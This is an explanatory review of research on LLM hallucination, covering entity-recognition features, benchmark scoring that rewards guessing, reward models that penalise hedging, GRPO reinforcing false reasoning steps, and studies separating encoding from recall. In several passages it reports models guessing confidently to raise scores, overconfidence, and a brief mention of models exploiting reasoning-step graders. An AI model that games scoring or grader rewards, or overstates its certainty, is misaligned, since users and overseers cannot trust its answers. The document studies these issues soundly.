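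Later work found part of the signal inside the network. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of thing. Some features became active when a prompt named a film, city, song or basketball player that the model could recall facts about, and others became active for unfamiliar names. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat version of the model refuse questions about known entities. Strengthening the "known" features made it make up facts about unknown ones.

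Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. This supports the argument for post-training because it suggests that post-training gave a new use to a signal the base model already had.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead to a refusal are active by default. If the question is about someone the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the refusal and the model answers that he plays basketball. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the refusal, so the model replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

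The mechanism can misfire when a model recognises a name but can't recall the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Apparently, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model couldn't recall one of his papers, so it guessed. This would make hallucination most likely on half-familiar subjects. A model declines questions about people absent from its training data and correctly answers questions about people who appear there often, but it may do neither for someone whose name appeared only a few hundred times.

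A model's answers can also contradict what it says it knows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" was added before the same question. On another question, the model said it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when the added words came first. After further training, it answered "lignite" in both forms and declined the other question in both forms. These are only illustrations, but in the lignite case the model clearly had the knowledge already, and the training changed whether it used it.

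### Why guessing pays

Goldberg's argument assumes that a made-up answer scores worse than an abstention, but when a test counts only accuracy, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, and a guess might be right. Kalai and colleagues state more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever probabilities it assigns to the answers the grader might accept. They imagine a Model A that signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a similar Model B that always guesses when unsure. Model B would outscore Model A on most benchmarks.

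To see how common such grading is, they examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge and SWE-bench for software. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, but even under its rubric an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Language models also grade some of the other benchmarks, so a wrong answer that sounds right will occasionally earn the point.

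OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It argues that developers compete on evaluation scores and so build models that guess. This argument about incentives is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test whether changing the benchmarks would change the models. The arithmetic applies more directly to reinforcement learning when the reward is a right-or-wrong check.

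The scoring rule that Wei and colleagues proposed starts from a penalty, which determines how confident a model must be before answering pays. Kalai and colleagues start from the confidence threshold, t, and set the penalty to match, so that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t) / (1 − t)

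For any t below 1, this is positive exactly when q is above t. The table gives the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

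A model that is 80% confident should answer when t is 0.5 or 0.75 and abstain when t is 0.9. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay from 67% confidence.)

India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues make two newer suggestions. The first is to build penalties into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing. The second is to state the confidence threshold in each question. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often will score better under some graders and worse under others. If it is stated, the best policy under every grader is to answer when confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. A tester can then vary the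 threshold and check whether the model's error rate changes as it should.

Goldberg suggested a similar training reward in 2023: very high for a right answer, fairly low for an abstention and strongly negative for an error. He warned that it "is not easy to get right", because a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often. Researchers have since trained models with such penalties, so experiments can now test this concern.

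More knowledge doesn't remove the need for such a rule. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% in real use, however large the model, because some questions are ambiguous or ask for information that isn't available. Web search doesn't remove the need either, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

### Whether small models can know their limits

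OpenAI argues that a model can be reliable without knowing everything, so reliability isn't limited to the largest models. Its example is the small model that knows no Māori. The argument rests on the claim that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. For instance, a model that knows nothing about birthdays can be perfectly calibrated by giving each date a probability of 1/365. Because every probability is so low, it has good reason to decline to answer.

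But calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gets 30% of questions right and reports 30% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it answered only when its confidence was above 50%, it would decline every question, including the 30% it would have got right. It needs to assign higher confidence to those answers than to the rest, and a larger model may do this better. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with scale. The work on known entities also suggests that the difficulty lies with half-familiar subjects, and a small model has many of them. So OpenAI is right that a small model can avoid errors with little compute, but it may have to give up more correct answers to do so.

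### What an abstention is worth

A supporter of pre-training can accept all this and still object that post-training a model to abstain hides the gaps in its knowledge without filling them. Someone who asks for a date and gets "I don't know" still doesn't have the date, and a model that declined every question would make no false claims but would be useless.

The reply is that only errors mislead users. After an abstention, users know to look elsewhere, but a plausible wrong date gives them no reason to. OpenAI says that "errors are worse than abstentions", and its rules for model behavior rank admitting uncertainty above confidently giving information that may be wrong. Abstentions also make the remaining answers more trustworthy. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini got almost the same number of questions right, but gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained more often. Only 46% of the answers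 it gave were right, though that was nearly double the 24% for o4-mini.

How much this matters depends on how harmful an error is compared with the value of a right answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses p points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26p per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75p. The more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once p exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04, so almost any user should prefer it to o4-mini. The case for caution is weaker against GPT-4.5, a larger model that almost never declined to answer but got far more right. It scores 62.5 − 37.1p on the same test, which beats gpt-5-thinking-mini unless p exceeds about 3.6. By that measure, a student using a chatbot for a pub quiz should choose GPT-4.5, though a doctor checking a dose might reasonably choose gpt-5-thinking-mini. Looking up the dose would be better than relying on either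 model.

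## The case that usual post-training makes hallucination worse

Vempala and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) both point out that ordinary post-training usually scores "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. On a third view, more of this training will therefore lead to more confident errors, and what developers reward matters more than how much they train.

Rewards can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Human raters and reward models tend to mark down answers that express doubt. A checker that looks only at the final answer will reward any false statements the model made on the way to it. (Supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may do harm too, as Schulman argued, but that is a problem with the examples and not with the reward.)

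### How people judge confident answers

Schulman suspected that raters reward whatever sounds convincing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked the answers for errors themselves and compared their findings with those of crowdworkers. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. In another test, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score more than any other fault, and far more than a factual error did.

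Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that in public datasets of human preferences, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in the rejected answers. The raters seem to have disliked expressions of doubt without particularly liking expressions of certainty.

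The gap in the data was small, but a reward model trained on these datasets scored plain answers much higher than others. When Zhou and colleagues gave it only the opening words of an answer, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In a trivia game, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so a model that merely stops hedging will sound certain to its users.

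People also favor longer answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models that people had rated in 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, while the same increase in refusal or disclaimer language was associated with a rating 2.1 points lower. People also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. These are correlations, and longer answers may often have been better, but making more claims also creates more chances for error.

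### Reward models that mark down doubt

Newer reward models are still biased against answers that express doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including the top-ranked one on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark for reward models. They took right and wrong answers from four sets of questions and began some of the answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank plain right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers.

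The models generally ranked plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, though one model did the opposite on one set of questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the leaderboard's top model ranked the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the five models picked the right answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The top model then picked it on only 46% of MMLU questions, which is worse than chance.

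The bias towards length has changed more. The oldest of the five models strongly favored long answers, but several newer ones penalized them. One of the newer models picked the right answer to maths problems 81% of the time when that answer was concise and 56% when it was wordy. Its developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. So developers can deliberately change a reward model's biases, though not always by the right amount.

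Fein and colleagues didn't test how much of the bias passes to a model trained with these rewards. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that models' stated confidence was higher after preference training, and that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whether or not the answers were good.

### False steps on the way to right answers

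An automatic checker that compares an answer with a key avoids the bias towards confident prose, but it usually checks only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Developers encourage reasoning models to try ideas and backtrack from mistakes. This works well for counting the letters in a word, but on a factual question it can lead a model to propose that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract this, and then correctly name Everest as the highest mountain.

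Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for RLVR, rewards this entire attempt. For each question, the model generates a group of attempts, and the checker gives each one a reward R. GRPO then calculates an advantage for attempt i:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an attempt with a negative one. So if Everest is the right answer, the sentence about Arizona in the same attempt gets the same credit as the answer.

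Such flaws are common. *FAPO* (2025) reports that, across various models before training, 20–40% of attempts that reached the right answer contained flawed reasoning. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, did not. Most of R1's errors came from false steps in its reasoning. Li and Ng suspected that rewarding only final answers caused this, but comparing two finished models can't show that R1 learned false statements because training rewarded them.

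### Testing whether models learn their own false statements

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested this directly in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train six open models, four Qwen3 and two Olmo, with up to 30 billion parameters. The training questions came from two datasets, QuALITY and TriviaQA. QuALITY asks about particular articles and short books, and the models had to answer from memory, so Atmakuru and Goyal first trained base models on the texts, then applied supervised fine-tuning and finally reinforcement learning. For TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia, they started from the developers' finished models.

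The models made eight attempts at each question. Atmakuru and Goyal picked one attempt with a right answer and used GPT-4.1-mini to find a false statement in its reasoning. They checked the statement against the story or the web, then wrote a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. For example, if the statement was that Everest is in Arizona, the question might ask where Everest is. A model "recalls" the statement if it picks the falsehood.

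The memorization score for a false statement h is

m(h) = average recall of h at later checkpoints − recall of h at the last checkpoint before the model trained on it

Atmakuru and Goyal compared nine checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from the start of reinforcement learning to the end of one pass through the questions. Across the six models and two datasets, the score averaged 4.83 percentage points. As a control, they extracted false statements from attempts at questions they never used for training, and recall of those statements rose by only 0.17 points.

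They also replaced one of the options with "none of the above". When training had rewarded a false statement, models chose this option 7.23 points less often. The table breaks down both results and adds a second control, which uses false statements from attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Its figures are averages over the six models.

| Source of the false statement | Recall, QuALITY | Recall, TriviaQA | "None of the above", QuALITY | "None of the above", TriviaQA |
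|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a right answer | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Attempts with a wrong answer | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |
| Questions not used in training | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |

The second control is the strongest evidence that the reward matters. The models generated both groups of statements while training on the same questions, but recall rose only when the final answer was right. If training had made the models more confident about everything, recall should have risen in both groups.

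Retracting a statement made almost no difference to its score on TriviaQA, where retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points for any model. This fits how GRPO assigns credit, since it reinforces both the false sentence and the retraction. The model may then repeat the false sentence without the retraction when answering a later question.

Models generally still recalled these statements after a second pass through the training questions. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, produced similar scores. Atmakuru and Goyal also tried a KL penalty, which discourages training from moving a model far from its starting point. It lowered the average QuALITY score by only 0.52 points, though they tested only one penalty strength.

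### Why hard questions do the most damage

Memorization was generally strongest on questions that a model rarely got right. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this comes from how GRPO scales rewards within a group. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and a share p of the attempts are right, then the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of

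(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

This is large when p is small. The table gives the values for a group of eight attempts.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Each right attempt, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 |

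When only one attempt in a group of eight is right, a false statement in that attempt gets seven times as much reinforcement as it would if seven were right. The extra weight is useful in mathematics, where a rare success may contain a method worth learning, but a rare success at recalling a date may be just a lucky guess surrounded by false statements.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), that division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that it also pushes models towards overconfident predictions when outcomes are partly random, and that models trained without it stay calibrated. But the last column of the table suggests that dropping the division would only partly solve the problem here, because a lone right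 attempt would still get 1.75 times the reinforcement of a right attempt in an evenly split group, down from 2.65 times. Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test this explanation by changing the algorithm, and models may also be easier to mislead on subjects they know little about.

### How much the experiment proves

Picking a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal don't treat their scores as rates of hallucination in free answers. But they found that the probability of the model generating the false statement in response to the question rose sharply after the update. This measure is closer to ordinary use, though it still doesn't count false answers.

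Training also mostly strengthened errors the models already leaned towards. Just before the update, they picked the false statement 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, where chance would give 25%. The QuALITY figure is hard to interpret because the options generally didn't include a true answer. In a hand-checked sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 did include one. On those, the model chose the true answer 27 times before the update and 15 times after, while its choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that reinforced falsehoods can displace facts a model could previously pick out.

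Meanwhile, over two passes through the training data, accuracy on test questions rose by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning also made models less likely to recall false statements from failed attempts on TriviaQA, as the earlier table shows. Atmakuru and Goyal therefore show one way training can teach falsehoods, but they don't show that the trained models state more falsehoods overall.

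### Whether better rewards would fix it

Defenders of post-training can reply that these are faults of the reward, so developers should fix the reward instead of training less. There is good evidence that developers can fix reward models. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. This cut the average penalty for hedging a right answer from 22.6 points to almost nothing and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%.

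Leng and colleagues changed the reward calculation instead. In one of their methods, the model states its confidence s, from 0 to 1, and the reward becomes

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the reward model's score for the answer without the stated confidence, and r̄ is a running average of these scores. High confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. This method improved calibration while keeping accuracy about the same or better. But it depends on the reward model scoring true answers above false ones, so it can't help much with a date that neither model has learned.

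A reward that checks only final answers does little to discourage false statements that hardly affect the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that, even with such a reward, GRPO favors correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. If those two probabilities are α and β, the average advantage of correct reasoning is proportional to α − β. The gap is usually large in mathematics, since a false step tends to make the result wrong. But α and β are almost equal for something like an aside about Everest's location, because an error there hardly affects whether the model names the right mountain.

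The obvious remedy is to check the reasoning steps as well as the answer. Li and Ng used a language model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from a source such as Wikipedia. When an attempt had a positive advantage, they reversed the advantage's sign for any sentence the evidence contradicted, so training made that sentence less likely even though the answer was right. In their experiments with small Qwen and Llama models, this reduced hallucinations and improved mathematical reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) cuts an attempt off at an unfaithful step, has the model continue again from there, and rewards the better continuation. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) scores each step by how well it agrees with the model's other attempts, so it needs no outside evidence. That suits facts the model knows but sometimes gets wrong, though it could reward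 an error the model makes consistently.

Atmakuru and Goyal doubt that checking every step will be easy. Someone has to decide what counts as a single factual claim and how to verify it, and the verifier may be biased. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can learn to exploit a grader of reasoning steps instead of reasoning better. The number of checks is another obstacle. In the TriviaQA experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote about 13 sentences of reasoning per attempt, so checking them all would have taken roughly 350,000 checks in one pass through fewer than 4,000 questions. Frontier models train on far more questions and often write much longer reasoning.

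They worry more about retracted statements. Reasoning that proposes Arizona and then rejects it is arguably accurate as a whole, but the experiment suggests that the model still learns the false part. If developers penalize every false statement, they may discourage models from trying out ideas and correcting them, which is how reasoning models solve many mathematics problems. *FAPO* found a similar trade-off on reasoning tasks. Penalizing attempts that reached a right answer through flawed reasoning improved the final results but slowed progress early in training, when those attempts helped the model learn to produce better ones.

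## Whether the missing facts are already in the model

When a model gives a wrong name or date, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it never stored the right one or stored it and failed to recall it. More pre-training could fix the first problem, and post-training might fix the second.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, devised a test to separate missing facts from unrecalled ones. The researchers, at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write ten questions about each:

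- Two questions test encoding. The model sees the opening of the Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. It must either continue the text or answer a question about the missing part. This resembles the conditions under which it learned the fact.
- Four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the item that comes later in the article, and two reverse the question and ask for the item that comes first. Each direction has a formal and a conversational wording.
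- Four questions repeat the recall questions in multiple-choice form.

Calderon and colleagues put these questions to 13 models, eight times each, with and without thinking. If a model answers question q correctly c times and incorrectly i times, its grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

They count a fact as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, which the model always answers without thinking. They count it as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The grade leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers, but these made up less than 5% of responses, so most failures were false statements.

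### One fact, five outcomes

Calderon and colleagues use the example of the rock band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model's results on such a fact put it in one of five profiles:

- *Encoding failure.* The model can't complete the passage about the gig, and it can't answer the questions either, even with thinking.
- *Recall failure.* The model completes the passage, but fails at least one of the questions even with thinking. It may say correctly where Oasis first played, for example, but name the wrong band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk.
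- *Recall with thinking.* The model gets the answer wrong if it has to reply at once, but gets it right after writing out what it remembers about the band's early days in Manchester.
- *Direct recall.* The model answers all four questions without thinking.
- *Inference without encoding.* The model can't complete the passage, but reasons that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk. This is an educated guess that happens to be right.

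The table gives the share of facts in each profile for six of the models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of encoded facts that the model could recall, with or without thinking.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding | Encoded facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% | 89% |
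| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 0.9% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 0.4% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. When answering without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking cut those figures to 11% and 12%. GPT-5 had encoded about three quarters of the facts it still missed. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not encoding, now limits the strongest models.

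They also conclude that scaling doesn't necessarily improve recall. Scaling Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% and raised recall failures from 13% to 32%. But a model that has encoded more facts also has more it can fail to recall. The smallest Gemma recalled only 10% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 59% for the largest. Larger models were therefore better at both storing and recalling facts, so these results also support scaling pre-training.

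### Rare facts and reversed questions

Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models did badly on facts that few documents mention. Calderon and colleagues looked for the same pattern by comparing facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. The gap in recall was much wider, with the model directly recalling 63.3% of the facts it had encoded from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

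This model, then, has trouble with rare Wikipedia facts mostly because it fails to recall them. Pre-training may still contribute, since a model has presumably read popular facts more often and in more varied wording, which could make them easier to recall.

Reversed questions were also harder. Without thinking, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the forward questions and 74.0% of the reversed ones about facts it had encoded. But with multiple-choice answers, most of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the rest did about equally well on both. A model that had learned the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk in only one direction should struggle with the reversed question in either format. However, multiple choice lets a model rule out wrong options, so a correct choice doesn't prove that it had stored the link. The wording of the questions made no significant difference.

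### How far the result stretches

The definitions make recall failures more likely. A fact counts as encoded if the model correctly answers either of two heavily prompted questions, but it counts as known only if the model correctly answers all four unprompted questions. Calderon and colleagues chose these criteria because a single success shows that the fact is there, while robust knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks. GPT-5 directly passed all four questions for only 65% of the facts it had encoded, well below its results on either direction alone. A user usually asks only one question, and so will meet fewer recall failures than the headline figures suggest.

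The passage also gives the model many clues. In one example from the benchmark, it names the singer, drummer and keyboardist of the Scottish band Love and Money, then stops just before the bassist's name. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove answers that a model could guess from the passage, and the strongest models still encoded nearly everything when the pass mark rose from 50% to 99%. But a model might complete the passage by reproducing a memorised sentence that it can't use in any other setting. If so, stating the fact in more ways during pre-training might be a good remedy. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding self-generated questions and answers to the pre-training data, so post-training is not necessarily the way to fix a recall failure.

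The choice of facts matters even more. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia partly because models were likely to have encoded its contents, which made the test usable on small models. The figure of 95–98% is therefore weak evidence about a fact that appears once on a local council's website. Li still finds that larger open models know more obscure facts. Most of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested on specialist questions gave more wrong answers than right ones, and many of those errors may have occurred because the models never stored the relevant facts.

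### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Other researchers have looked for unexpressed knowledge without relying on Wikipedia passages. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they formed every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, then calculated

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

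They calculated K with scores based on the model's output probabilities, including P(True), the probability the model gives that an answer is right. They also calculated it with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether an answer is right. If K is higher with the probe, the model contains information that its output probabilities don't reflect. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it couldn't learn the test answers.

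For example, one question for Gemma 2 9B was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but a BMW engine has the same name. The question had two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. The model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though the probe ranked it first.

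Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

Such knowledge is hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 attempts, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. The three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it, and in the Volvo example the question contains a strong hint.

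Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers at least two tokens long. The share was 40–50% in all but the three weakest models, and it didn't shrink with size, even at 70 billion parameters. This is a useful independent check on the Gekhman and Calderon studies, which share Gekhman as an author.

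A hint can help even without knowledge of the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might still guess Paris if told that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore also gave four of the models a wrong start of the same type, such as "L" for London, to which the model had assigned about the same probability as the correct one. They used only questions for which the correct start wasn't among the model's leading candidates. The models continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models evidently had some relevant knowledge, but the modest difference suggests that guesswork also accounts for some of the corrected errors.

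### How thinking helps a model remember

A model can sometimes find an answer by thinking first, even when the question requires no calculation or chain of deduction. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts it had not encoded. Thinking therefore seems mainly to help models recall what they have stored. Inference could explain part of the difference, however, because a model that lacks one fact about a subject may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Thinking helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. In GPT-5, it cut the gap between forward and reversed questions from nine points to two.

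In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why this works. They compared the same models with thinking on and off, so the stored knowledge was identical. Thinking made correct answers more common and produced some that almost never appeared without it. On a corrected subset of SimpleQA, it nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once in many attempts.

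Part of the benefit came simply from generating more text. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the SimpleQA subset rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% it reached with normal thinking. On a set of simpler questions about people, places and works, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%, compared with 56.9% for normal thinking. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra computation. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler lowered performance on the SimpleQA subset.

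The content of the thinking also mattered, especially for answers the model rarely found. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from its thinking, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest with thinking turned off, and the model again named the right king. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length.

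But the model generates these facts itself, and some of them are false. On the SimpleQA subset, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose stated facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. Thinking can therefore lead a model toward or away from the right fact, which may partly explain why some reasoning models hallucinate more than their predecessors.

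The benefits of thinking seem to depend on training. When Calderon and colleagues only prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, most became more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right consistently. Models that developers had trained to think improved on both measures. The two groups of models also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that post-training has already closed part of the recall gap in models such as GPT-5. However, the model has to think before answering even a simple question.

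### Training models to recall more

Developers usually train models to reason on mathematics and code, so the models may never have learned to reason well about what they remember. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a small sign of this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across four reasoning models and two sets of questions, but it didn't help most of the models with mathematics.

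They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. The reward was 1 for an exact answer, 0.5 for a longer answer that contained the right one and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for bad formatting. The reward did not depend on the reasoning. After training, the model named Kim Campbell as Canada's first woman prime minister. It had previously said that Canada had never had one.

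In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could improve recall without reasoning. They rewarded models for correct short answers and removed test questions whose facts appeared in the training questions, so any improvement had to come from facts the training hadn't supplied. The table compares accuracy before and after training. Ma and Hewitt trained only on TriviaQA, while Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each set of questions. The two groups also graded answers differently.

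| Questions | Ma and Hewitt, GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% → 70.0% | 63.5% → 69.9% |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.7% → 34.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5% → 27.6% | not tested |
| PopQA (includes many little-known subjects) | not tested | 23.5% → 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% → 4.1% (not significant) | 5.4% → 4.7% |

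Yang and colleagues' evidence suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. After training on Natural Questions, the models were as likely to answer correctly at least once in one or two attempts as they had been in 16 or 32 attempts before. With 256 attempts, the original models did almost as well as the trained ones. Training also led models to answer correctly 6–13% of the test questions they had never got right in 128 attempts. Models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar gains, and training on one set of questions generally improved results on others, except where SimpleQA was involved.

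The most useful training questions were ones the model almost never got right. Questions it had failed in all 128 attempts made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full dataset, because the model occasionally answered one correctly during training and the reward reinforced that answer. Atmakuru and Goyal found that such rare successes can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models answer without reasoning.

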